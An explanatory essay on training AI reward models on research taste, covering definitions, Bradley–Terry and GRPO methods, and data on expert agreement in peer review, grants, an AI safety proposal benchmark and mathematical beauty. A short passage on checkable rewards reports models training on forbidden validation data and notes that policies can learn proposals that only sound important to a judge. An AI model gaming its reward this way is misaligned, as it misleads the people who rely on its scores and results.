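# Can research taste be learned as a reward signal, and whose taste would it encode?

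## What is research taste, and why train an AI system on it?

Research taste is the ability to judge which research is worth doing before anyone knows the outcome. Scientists have long used the word for something they recognise in good colleagues and find hard to teach. In 2026 several groups trained AI models to imitate it, using records of what experts prefer or what other scientists cite. They then used those models to reward other AI systems for the research they proposed. Whether that can work depends largely on what taste means, and people use the word in several ways.

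A machine-learning group might have money for only one project next year and have to choose between two proposals. The first is a survey that would apply an established method for reading a neural network's internal states to twenty newer models and publish the results as a reference table. The second would try to develop a theory of why networks that learn from different data often end up with similar internal structure. The survey will almost certainly give other groups something they can use. The theory may well fail, but if it works it could change what people choose to put in such tables. The group can't test either proposal without doing the work, which would take the year. Even then, it would know only how one project went and would have to guess about the other.

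### What the word covers

In its narrowest common meaning, research taste is about choosing which problems to work on. Chris Olah uses the term in roughly this sense in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). In an interview from the same year, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah also counts the choice of how to attack a problem as taste, and distinguishes taste from technique, the hands-on skill of training models or handling glassware. Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside neural networks, uses the term much more broadly in *My research process*. There, taste is whatever guides a researcher through any open-ended decision in a project, such as which anomaly to chase, which experiment will give a clear answer, or which finding to build the write-up around.

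*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides this broad notion into strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to work on it. Tactical taste includes designing experiments and interpreting their results. The two probably develop at different speeds, because an experiment can produce results within hours or days, while Nanda estimates that feedback on a choice of problem can take months or years. Nanda still uses one term for both because he thinks getting better at one kind of judgement often helps with the others. That is a mentor's impression rather than a measurement. If it is wrong, a model that designs excellent experiments may still be unable to tell which problems are worth studying.

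People also speak of taste in finished work, as when a mathematician calls a proof elegant or deep, or a referee calls a result important. Strictly, this falls outside research taste because the outcome is already known, but most of the data are of this kind. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, point out that most existing tests of research judgement are retrospective. These tests either ask a model to rank completed papers or compare the model's ideas with papers that later had a high impact. A model could rank papers well by recognising what success looks like once it has been written up, which is presumably easier than foreseeing it.

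### Three definitions

Working scientists tend to describe taste as personal. In *Conversation with Chen-Ning Yang*, the physicist advises even graduate students to develop their own taste in ideas, questions and approaches. He attributes that taste to talent, family, early teachers, temperament and luck. Yang's father discouraged him from mathematics because he thought China did not need it, and two professors in wartime Kunming steered him into young fields of physics that later became major ones. On this account, two excellent physicists can have different tastes without either being mistaken.

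Olah allows more for the possibility that taste is wrong. One exercise in Olah's notes is to ask how one's own taste, and that of one's community, has been wrong over the last few years. In the interview, Olah compares research to a market and describes trying to beat it by working on things that most of the community undervalues. So Olah's idea of good taste includes correctly disagreeing with one's community.

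Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, start from the community instead. They cite David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and they look for that verdict in citations. Write c_t(p) for the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t after publication. The potential impact of the paper is the expected number, summed over all future years:

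I(p) = E[c_1(p)] + E[c_2(p)] + E[c_3(p)] + …

Good judgement then means picking the paper with the larger I from two papers in the same field and period. Good ideation means proposing ideas with a large I. The full sum can never be observed, so in practice a count over a limited number of years replaces it.

This definition favors risky work more than it may seem to, because it uses expected citations. Suppose the survey would certainly collect 80 citations, while the theory has a 5% chance of 2,000 and otherwise gets none. The theory's expected count is 100, so it scores higher under the formula. But in a record of outcomes for such pairs, the survey gets more citations 95 times out of 100, so a model trained to predict the winner will learn to pick the survey. The record also lacks most of the failures, since a theory that comes to nothing seldom becomes a paper. And if the community takes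 up a neglected idea after fifteen years, those citations count in the infinite sum but not in a five-year one, which is a problem for anyone who, like Olah, wants to beat the market.

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but they measure only the experimental side. Given a fixed problem with a numerical score, they compare how much computing time an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours on a graphics processor and the model takes 20, the model has twice the expert's experimental taste. A separate coding agent writes and runs every experiment, for humans and models alike, so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Doubling taste in this sense does as much for progress on the task as running the same experiments on hardware twice as fast. But this definition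 can't help the group with one year's money choose between the survey and the theory, because it applies only after someone has chosen a problem and found a way to score the work.

### How judgements become a reward

According to Olah, research taste is hard to acquire because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback only a few times a year. Olah suggests writing down a list of ideas and having a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10. The ratings are a proxy, less informative than doing the research but far quicker to get. Nanda similarly describes a mentor as supplying labels, and doing the research oneself as slow reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. Training a model on the mentor's ratings extends this exercise, since the model can keep rating ideas when the mentor is unavailable.

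It also inherits the mentor's blind spots. In a reply that Olah collected, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy blamed most past errors on listening to respected mentors and said the best work had come from ideas everybody first called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people don't usually ask for advice from those whose dismissed ideas really were useless.

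The first of the standard procedure's three steps is to collect pairwise comparisons, in which a rater (a person or a model) looks at two papers, proposals or ideas and picks the better one. Tong and colleagues argue that comparing two ideas is easier and more reliable than scoring one, because there is no agreed scale. One rater's 7 out of 10 can be another's 5. The comparisons can come from experts who read proposals for the purpose, or from a community signal, meaning evidence of collective judgement such as citations, review scores or the journal that accepted a paper. Community signals are plentiful. Tong and colleagues derived 720,341 labelled pairs from citation counts.

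Two numbers describe how far raters agree. The agreement rate is the share of pairwise comparisons on which two raters choose the same item. Leaving out ties, two people who flip coins will agree about 50% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. If two raters agree on 68 pairs out of 100 and chance agreement is 50%, their kappa is (0.68 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.36. The correction for chance matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Two referees who each reject 80% of papers at random will also agree on about 68% of papers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but their kappa is 0.

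The next step is to fit a reward model, which learns from the comparisons to score or rank new work. The usual formula goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Every item gets a score r, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater will prefer one to the other:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the theory scores 1.2 and the survey 0.4, the chance that a rater prefers the theory is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. Equal scores give 50%, and adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the network that produces the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If a rater picks the survey, training pushes its score up and the theory's down. This push is more than twice as strong as the opposite push when a rater picks the theory, because the scores gave the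 survey a lower chance of being picked.

The Bradley–Terry formula makes the substantive assumption that all research can be placed on a single line. If A beats B three times in four and B beats C three times in four, the formula implies that A beats C nine times in ten, even if raters choose differently. The scores also hide disagreement. A hundred raters with no preference between the theory and the survey produce equal scores, and so does a group in which fifty always prefer the theory and fifty always prefer the survey. The reward model that Tong and colleagues built doesn't use scores. It reads two titles and abstracts, reasons in writing and picks one, but it still has to give one answer for everybody.

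In the last step, the reward model trains the policy, which is the model that proposes research. Tong and colleagues use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy receives a prompt containing a published paper and a request for a follow-up idea, and writes several different answers. Each answer gets a reward. Training then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely, in proportion to how many standard deviations each reward is from that average. To limit how far training changes the policy, GRPO caps how much the policy can gain from changing its behaviour in one update and penalises it for drifting too far from a reference model.

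Tong and colleagues compute the rewards by holding a round-robin tournament among the ideas. With four ideas there are six comparisons, and each idea's reward is the share of its three comparisons that it wins. If the ideas win three, two, one and zero comparisons, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which GRPO converts to about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The average reward is always one half, however good the ideas are, so checking whether the policy has improved requires comparing its ideas with those of the model before training. Tong and colleagues made this comparison, and the trained policy did better.

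### Rewards that a machine can check

Much of the recent progress of AI in mathematics and programming relies on rewards that can be checked automatically, such as whether a proof checker accepts a formal proof or whether a program passes its tests. These checks don't involve taste, although choosing which theorem to prove or which program to write takes a lot of it.

Models sometimes cheat on checkable tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn audited every run for scores obtained by forbidden means, and the most common violation was training on validation data. Because a rule prohibited this, an auditor could cite it and throw the result out. When a policy learns to write proposals that a reward model scores highly merely because they sound important, it is much harder to say which rule it has broken.

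Tong and colleagues' method uses both kinds of reward. Their judge trains on a checkable reward, 1 if its choice matches the citation record and 0 if it does not. The policy writes new ideas that nobody has had the chance to cite, so it trains on the judge's assessments instead.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI systems now prove theorems, write code and run experiments, and the companies that build them are using them to build their successors. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.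 According to OpenAI's November figures, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did far better at checking on training runs than at the harder coding work, where they failed three-quarters of the time.

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. For example, if choosing what to do takes 10 days of a 100-day project and everything else becomes ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, and more than half of that time goes to choosing.

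It is harder to tell how much of the choosing agents already do. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. That is weak evidence, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and the project's code may run to thousands of lines. More direct evidence comes from a risk assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports that METR looked at agents inside four frontier companies and saw no sign that any company was leaving its research agenda or budget to them.

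Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*) see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. In METR's latest tests, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) had models design new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Neither result shows whether the models chose badly or carried out a reasonable choice badly. But the best model that Jaffe and Sherburn tested beat their human experts at choosing experiments, though on problems that came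 with a score and quick feedback.

A likely reason for the gap is that research taste lacks a clear reward to train on. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but as Newsroom America relays, it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction. A reward model trained on human judgements would provide the missing reward, if the judgements are good enough. Anthropic, which built a test of AI models from the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers, thinks the benefit would be large, because some proposals matter far more than others and a poor initial direction can waste a lot of time. Human judgement has to serve as the ground truth on tasks this hard to verify, but Anthropic found that human judges often disagree.

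## How often do experts agree on which research is worth doing?

Journals, conferences and funding agencies routinely ask several experts to judge the same work, so there are decades of records on how often they agree. Most concern finished papers, but some concern grant proposals, which are a closer test of research taste. In both cases, two experts usually agree only slightly more often than chance.

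### Journals and conferences

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies of journal refereeing covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.21. If referees recommended half of all manuscripts, a kappa of 0.17 would mean that two referees agreed on 58.5% of them. Many of the studies instead reported an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between manuscripts rather than from reviewers scoring the same manuscript differently. The average ICC was 0.34.

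Even these figures may be too high. Studies that covered more manuscripts tended to find less agreement, as one would expect if small studies that found low agreement went unpublished. Bornmann and colleagues conclude that studies reporting high agreement deserve less trust than those reporting low agreement.

Critics of kappa object that it can be low even when referees mostly agree. If two referees each reject 80% of papers and give the same verdict on 80% of them, their kappa is only 0.375. If they each rejected half, the same agreement would give 0.6. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* uses an alternative statistic to argue that peer review is more reliable than its reputation suggests. It found that referees at a German journal agreed substantially about which papers to accept, but not about which to reject. The criticism of kappa is reasonable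 when comparing journals with different rejection rates. It matters less for training a reward model, because in a pairwise comparison neither answer is rarer than the other.

A more direct test is to run the whole selection process twice. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did this in 2014 and 2021 by sending a random tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021, they disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

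Those rates make the committees' agreement look stronger than it is, because both committees reject most papers. Two committees that each accepted a random 22.7% of papers, the average rate in the 2021 experiment, would disagree on 35.1% of all papers. The real committees disagreed 35% less often than that, which gives a kappa of 0.35. The kappa for 2014 works out to 0.31. In both years, about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

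Agreement was much worse at the top. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance would have produced about one. The numbers are small, and the chairs who made these selections considered how many people a paper would interest as well as its quality. Still, the low overlap is a bad sign for using a reward model to pick out the few best ideas rather than discard the worst.

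Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs of the 203 disputed papers what had happened and received answers about 99 of them. In 48% of responses, the chair said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In another 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. In some cases, one committee had found a faulty proof or a close precedent that the other had missed. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

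The conference also asked co-authors to rank the papers they had submitted together. They disagreed about a third of the time, although they presumably knew the work better than any reviewer. So unfamiliarity with a paper can't fully explain the disagreement among experts.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a score is personal opinion. They split reviewer j's score for paper i into three parts:

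score_ij = f_i + b_j + e_ij

Here f_i is the part of the score that reviewers of paper i share, b_j is how generous reviewer j is in general, and e_ij is reviewer j's particular opinion of paper i. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

Reviewers' personal opinions probably account for a larger share of the variance in scores than Cortes and Lawrence estimate. They treat their estimate as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' scores, but that correlation was between committee averages, and each paper had at least three reviewers. Averaging three scores cuts the variance of the personal part to a third, so the committees' averages should have correlated at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. Working backwards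 from 0.55 gives a correlation of only about 0.29 between two single reviewers. The same calculation for the initial scores in 2021 gives 0.31. The committees may have correlated less than the estimate predicts because reviewers on the same committee influenced one another, which would make their shared opinion look like a property of the paper.

Later work still uses these two experiments as its reference point. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) begins its case for redesigning conference review with them. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates reviewer noise without sending any paper to a second committee, using 2017 to 2025 records from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Its simulated committees of three reviewers disagreed at about the rate that NeurIPS observed in 2021.

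### Grant proposals

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied four Norwegian funders, with 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications in the main analysis. Reviewers scored each application from 1 to 7. The ICC of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 depending on the funder. It was 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund, where Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 23,414 ratings. Hesselberg and colleagues then asked how many reviewers it would take to make the average score reliable. If a single review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

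R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. They had 3 to 5 on average.

Reviewers can give an application similar scores and still have a low ICC. In the Norwegian data, a typical score lay only 0.57 points from the average for its application. Of the four funders, the Foundation Dam had the closest scores between reviewers but also the lowest ICC. Its applications differed little in their scores, so even small disagreements could change their order. People judging proposals from an AI system that has learned to write competent ones would face the same difficulty, since most of their choices would be between two decent ideas.

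Results from other funders vary. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2017) cites reliabilities of 0.19 to 0.23 for single reviewers, but also one study that found 0.80 after modelling more of the review process. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found high agreement among experts who assessed applications to a European fellowship scheme, even before they had discussed them. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) states that agreement among grant reviewers approaches zero, citing a 2018 study by Pier and colleagues of reviewers who evaluated the same applications to the US National Institutes of Health. The studies used different statistics, and the applications were more alike in some than in others, which may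 explain part of the spread.

The Norwegian results give little reason to expect that finding better reviewers would reduce disagreement much. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and correcting every score for its reviewer's general severity would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Specialists in an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted that they would agree more. Specialists may notice more of the issues on which informed people differ, or they may receive the most complicated applications. Reviewers responsible for an in-depth assessment disagreed about 6% less.

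Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. Hesselberg and colleagues describe it with terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher than others overall. Pattern noise comes from a judge's lasting reactions to certain kinds of case, such as a dislike of qualitative research. Occasion noise is the variation in the verdicts one judge would give on the same case on different days. If each reviewer scores an application only once, pattern noise can't be separated from occasion noise, although the two need different treatment when the scores are used as a reward.

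### Judging the bare idea

Reviewers of papers and grants respond to the methods, the writing and often the applicant's record, as well as the idea. Gong and colleagues removed most of these other influences by turning 120 recent management papers into short pitches that contained only the research question and its theoretical framing. They asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to rate eight pitches each on a four-level scale. Another 174 junior researchers gave 2,530 ratings.

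The editors and board members had a kappa of 0.047 and the junior researchers 0.032, using a version of the statistic for more than two raters. Both values indicate almost no agreement about which level a pitch belongs to. But kappa counts a disagreement between the top two levels as heavily as one between the top and the bottom. The senior panel scored 0.307 when Gong and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that gives credit for near misses. The panel's members shared a rough sense of which ideas were better but drew the boundaries between levels in different places. That supports the case for training on pairwise comparisons rather than scores.

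The panels also guessed the level of the journal that had published the paper behind each pitch. Gong and colleagues had classified the journals in advance, so the guesses could be checked. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The average editor or board member was right 36.2% of the time, and the average junior researcher 31.7%. Majority votes, excluding ties, were right 41.6% of the time for the senior panel and 40.8% for the junior one. The junior panel had many more votes per pitch, and its accuracy fell to 36.1% when it was reduced to the size of the senior panel. Among the senior raters, neither career stage nor confidence nor familiarity with the topic predicted who was right.

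These numbers are limited evidence for two reasons. The median editor or board member spent 923 seconds on all eight pitches, or less than two minutes on each. Every pitch also came from a published paper, so the worst ideas in the field were missing.

### How Anthropic looked for agreement

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, started from low agreement and tried to find the comparisons on which experts do agree. They built a benchmark at Anthropic from proposals for empirical research on AI safety. They began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's four-month fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated each proposal, and the team edited and expanded the list to 45 questions. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Models graded these over several rounds, with some human guidance, and kept three per question,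 partly by favouring proposals that resembled the human-written ones. This left 135 proposals, each about half a page long.

Ten AI safety researchers then rated the proposals, four to each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a typical idea from a language model and 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. After scoring alone, the four split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. Because the pairs talked separately, Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against those of the other two researchers, who had not heard its discussion.

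The table shows how often one rater's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other two raters, excluding ties. The confidence shown is that of the first rater, and the other two could have any level of confidence.

| Rater's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
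| Any | 53% | 49% |

The headline improvement, from 53% to 68%, required both discussion and the confidence filter. Discussion without the filter did not improve agreement with outsiders. The 68% is also based on only about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points even if the comparisons are treated as independent.

Baig and colleagues think that discussion added information, and they have some evidence. When they averaged confident raters' original scores with those of their discussion partners, agreement with the other pair was 57%, no better than before. But discussion could also have changed who felt confident. A researcher who has just heard a good argument for the other side may keep the same preference but report less confidence, which removes a contested comparison from the "strong" row. Hesselberg and colleagues raise a related worry about grant panels,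 where agreement after a meeting may come from deference or groupthink. Measuring agreement with people outside the discussion largely guards against that.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also allowed pairs of proposals written for different questions. This gave 166 pairs, but a single proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. About 40% of the labels came from one researcher.

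Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. For many pairs, nobody in the opposing group had scored both proposals, so the estimate often compares one person's score for the first with another person's score for the second, which adds noise if one of them marks more harshly. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The estimate also depends on which pairs the cap removed, and other ways of applying the cap gave estimates from 70% to 82%.

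### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used the model Claude Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings or how future AI systems would behave. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Confusing text accounted for 6%, and uncertainty about how well a proposal answered its question accounted for 5%. The remaining 19% fitted none of these categories.

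About a third of the disagreements were therefore mistakes or misunderstandings that a careful conversation could clear up. Differences in how researchers weigh a study's qualities are harder to resolve. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a study of whether attempts to bypass a model's safeguards leave detectable traces, because they saw it as a simple and necessary first step. The other thought this study lacked novelty and preferred a more surprising idea. Each understood the other's reasons, but neither changed their ranking.

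More time would presumably have reduced the misreadings. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone, or six minutes each, and the discussion added another four minutes. Baig and colleagues separately collected comparisons of longer proposals, without discussion or confidence ratings. Agreement was around 50%, and they concluded that the raters had needed both more time and a discussion.

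But more time alone probably would not bring consensus. NeurIPS reviewers report spending hours on each paper, yet the scores of any two reviewers correlate at only about 0.3. The in-depth reviewers in Norway took on more work than ordinary panel members and disagreed only slightly less. The six minutes spent on a judgment in TASTE are a good reason to distrust any single label, but weaker evidence that the same people would have agreed after a week.

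### From agreement to accuracy

An agreement rate of 53% looks almost worthless, but it can hide a fair amount of good judgement. Suppose every pair of proposals has one true order, and each rater finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement rate − 1)) / 2

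An agreement rate of 53% implies that each rater is right about 62% of the time. Agreement of 68% implies that each is right 80% of the time, and agreement of 77% implies 87%. Raters agree less often than they are right because they disagree whenever only one of them makes a mistake.

A majority vote then improves accuracy. With q at 0.62, a majority of five raters is right about 72% of the time and a majority of 25 about 90%. Three raters with q at 0.80 also reach 90%. At six minutes per proposal, 25 raters need a total of five hours to compare two proposals, while three need 36 minutes plus whatever it takes to make them that accurate.

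The 62% is uncertain because the 53% agreement rate comes from 370 comparisons and could easily be anywhere from 48% to 58%. At 58%, each rater would be right 70% of the time, and a majority of 25 would almost always be right. At 50%, raters would do no better than chance, and adding more wouldn't help. The formula also gives 53% agreement for raters who are right only 38% of the time, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether raters tend to be right or tend to be wrong in the same way. In an example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that choose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly without knowing which papers were good.

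One objection to TASTE is that it keeps only the easy pairs, and the same arithmetic indicates that the pairs it keeps are easier than the full set. If the filters had only found better raters, the people checking the labels would still have been right 62% of the time, and even a perfect label would have matched their preferences only 62% of the time. The observed rate was 77%, so the checkers must have done better on these pairs than on the full set. Discussion is unlikely to explain the difference, because agreement across all revised preferences was 49%.

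Choosing easy pairs is defensible for testing a model, because there is no sensible way to mark an answer when experts split evenly. But the unfiltered 53% is a better guide than the 77% to how often safety researchers agree about proposals in general. Clear cases also don't make up most of a researcher's choices. Nearly three-quarters of all the scores in the dataset were a 2 or a 3, and requiring a two-point gap left only about a third of the confident comparisons between proposals for the same question.

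### What averaging cannot remove

The calculation assumed that there is a true order to find. Suppose, though, that 62 out of 100 researchers in the field care most about novelty and always choose the risky theory over the safe survey, while the other 38 care most about feasibility and always choose the survey. They disagree even though nobody has misread either option.

Two researchers drawn at random from this field agree with probability 0.62² + 0.38², or 53%. A panel of 25 prefers the theory about 90% of the time. Both figures match the previous calculation, but here the 90% is the chance that the panel sides with the larger camp. In a field where 62% of researchers care most about feasibility, a panel of the same size would choose the survey just as often.

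To put this in terms of scores, divide the personal part of a rating in two:

score_ij = f_i + v_ij + e_ij

Here v_ij is the part of the score that reflects rater j's lasting values, and e_ij is a temporary error, such as a misreading. As more raters score the same proposal, the average of e_ij approaches zero if their errors are independent, and the average of v_ij approaches the value the group as a whole places on the proposal. Adding raters from the same group makes that estimate more precise, but it still reflects only that group's values. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel either. If all 25 raters are unaware of the same earlier paper, their vote will overstate the proposal's novelty, and their agreement will make the result look reliable.

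Asking the same people twice would help show whether their disagreement comes from random errors or different values. If raters make errors independently each time, one who is right 62% of the time will give the same answer twice only 53% of the time. Raters who disagree because of their values will repeat their answers. The two rounds need to be some weeks apart so that raters forget their first answers. The test would still not separate values from stubborn factual beliefs, such as a conviction that a certain technique never works. Checking those beliefs requires evidence, which may take years to arrive.

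Collecting separate scores for each criterion would also help. Cortes and Lawrence similarly recommend that conferences score the different aspects of a paper more clearly, so that chairs have more control over what kind of conference they run. A reward model could learn each criterion from many raters, and averaging would reduce the noise in their scores. Somebody would still have to combine the criteria. If the theory scores 5 for novelty and 2 for feasibility, and the survey scores 2 and 5, they tie at equal weights, so whoever sets the weights decides which project gets the year's money.

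## Do experts agree about elegance and depth?

Experts who judge papers and proposals disagree partly about facts, such as whether a method will work. A correct proof leaves few such questions open, yet mathematicians still call some correct proofs elegant and others ugly. That makes mathematics a good place to look for agreement about taste itself, and researchers have studied taste more closely there than in other fields. Their results seem to conflict. Mathematicians who rate a single proof disagree widely, but groups of mathematicians who compare pairs of equations or proofs produce similar rankings.

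### Rating one item at a time

The puzzle writer David Wells asked readers of a mathematics magazine to score 24 theorems for beauty from 0 to 10. *Are these the most beautiful?* (Wells, 1990) reports on 68 replies. Three famous results got the highest scores: Euler's identity (e^(iπ) = −1), Euler's formula relating the corners, edges and faces of a polyhedron, and the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Readers gave conflicting reasons for their scores, with some marking theorems down for lacking a simple proof and others for being too simple. Wells also wondered whether readers really found the top theorems beautiful or had absorbed their reputation.

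Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, asked 112 mathematicians about one proof. It shows that for any finite set of points in a plane that don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof considers every line through at least two of the points, and picks the line and the point off it that are closest together. If that line held three of the points, at least two would lie on the same side of the spot nearest the chosen point, counting the spot itself as part of both sides. Of those two, the one nearer the spot would then be even closer to the line joining the chosen point to the other, which contradicts the choice.

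The proof comes from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection inspired by Paul Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of perfect proofs. Its editors called this one "simply the best". But 60% of the mathematicians rated it below the midpoint of the aesthetic scale, and 32% rated it above. Neither their research area nor their career stage predicted their ratings.

Because the mathematicians rated only one proof, it is hard to tell a harsh marker from someone who disliked that proof. Inglis and Aberdein sorted them into three groups by their ratings. One group of 51 gave high marks for aesthetics, precision and usefulness, and another of 36 gave low marks for everything. Those two groups may differ partly in how generously they mark. The other 25 thought the proof useful but rated its aesthetics and precision low, which generosity can't explain. The aesthetic scale also combined "ingenious", "inspired",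 "profound" and "striking", though a mathematician could find a short geometric argument beautiful without finding it profound.

A proof's reputation can also affect how mathematicians rate it. In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2020), 203 mathematicians rated the same proof, and half of them were told which collection it came from. Pure mathematicians who knew the source rated the proof more highly than those who didn't. Applied mathematicians, who are probably less familiar with the collection, showed no such effect. Averaging more ratings wouldn't remove a shared influence like this.

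### Comparing pairs

Sa, Alcock and colleagues used pairwise comparisons in *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (2023) because people use rating scales differently. They recruited 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British mathematics undergraduates. Each person saw 20 random pairs from a set of 20 equations and picked the more beautiful one in each pair. Sa and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry scores to these choices.

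Agreement was measured by repeatedly drawing two groups of 12 people from the same population and correlating the groups' scores. The average correlation was 0.72 for each set of mathematicians and 0.70 for the undergraduates. In a separate experiment, 31 British mathematicians compared eight proofs, and the correlation between halves of the group was 0.64.

These correlations describe groups, and individuals agree much less. The British mathematicians' scores imply that two of them would agree on a pair of equations about 63% of the time, averaged over all 190 pairs. For the proofs, the figure is about 58%, roughly the same as for two journal referees. Both estimates are probably a little high, because random error exaggerates the gaps between scores.

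Agreement also varies greatly between pairs of equations. The scores imply that 98% of British mathematicians would prefer Euler's identity to the second Bianchi identity, a formula about curvature. Only about 59% would prefer 3² + 4² = 5² to the formula for the volume of a sphere in n dimensions.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing individuals with groups. A group of 12 can produce a fairly stable ranking even if any two of its members often disagree. Pairwise comparisons also remove differences in how generously people score, which a rating of one proof can't do. The 20 equations ranged from Pythagoras's theorem to specialist formulas, so some of the choices were easy.

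The two national groups gave similar rankings overall, with a few large differences:

| Equation or theorem | Rank among British mathematicians | Rank among Chinese mathematicians | Rank among British undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's identity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythagoras's theorem | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The derivative of eˣ is eˣ | 5 | 16 | 4 |
| Gauss–Bonnet theorem, linking a surface's curvature to its overall shape | 9 | 12 | 18 |
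| The number 1 as an infinite sum involving the zeta function | 15 | 8 | 14 |
| Second Bianchi identity | 20 | 20 | 19 |

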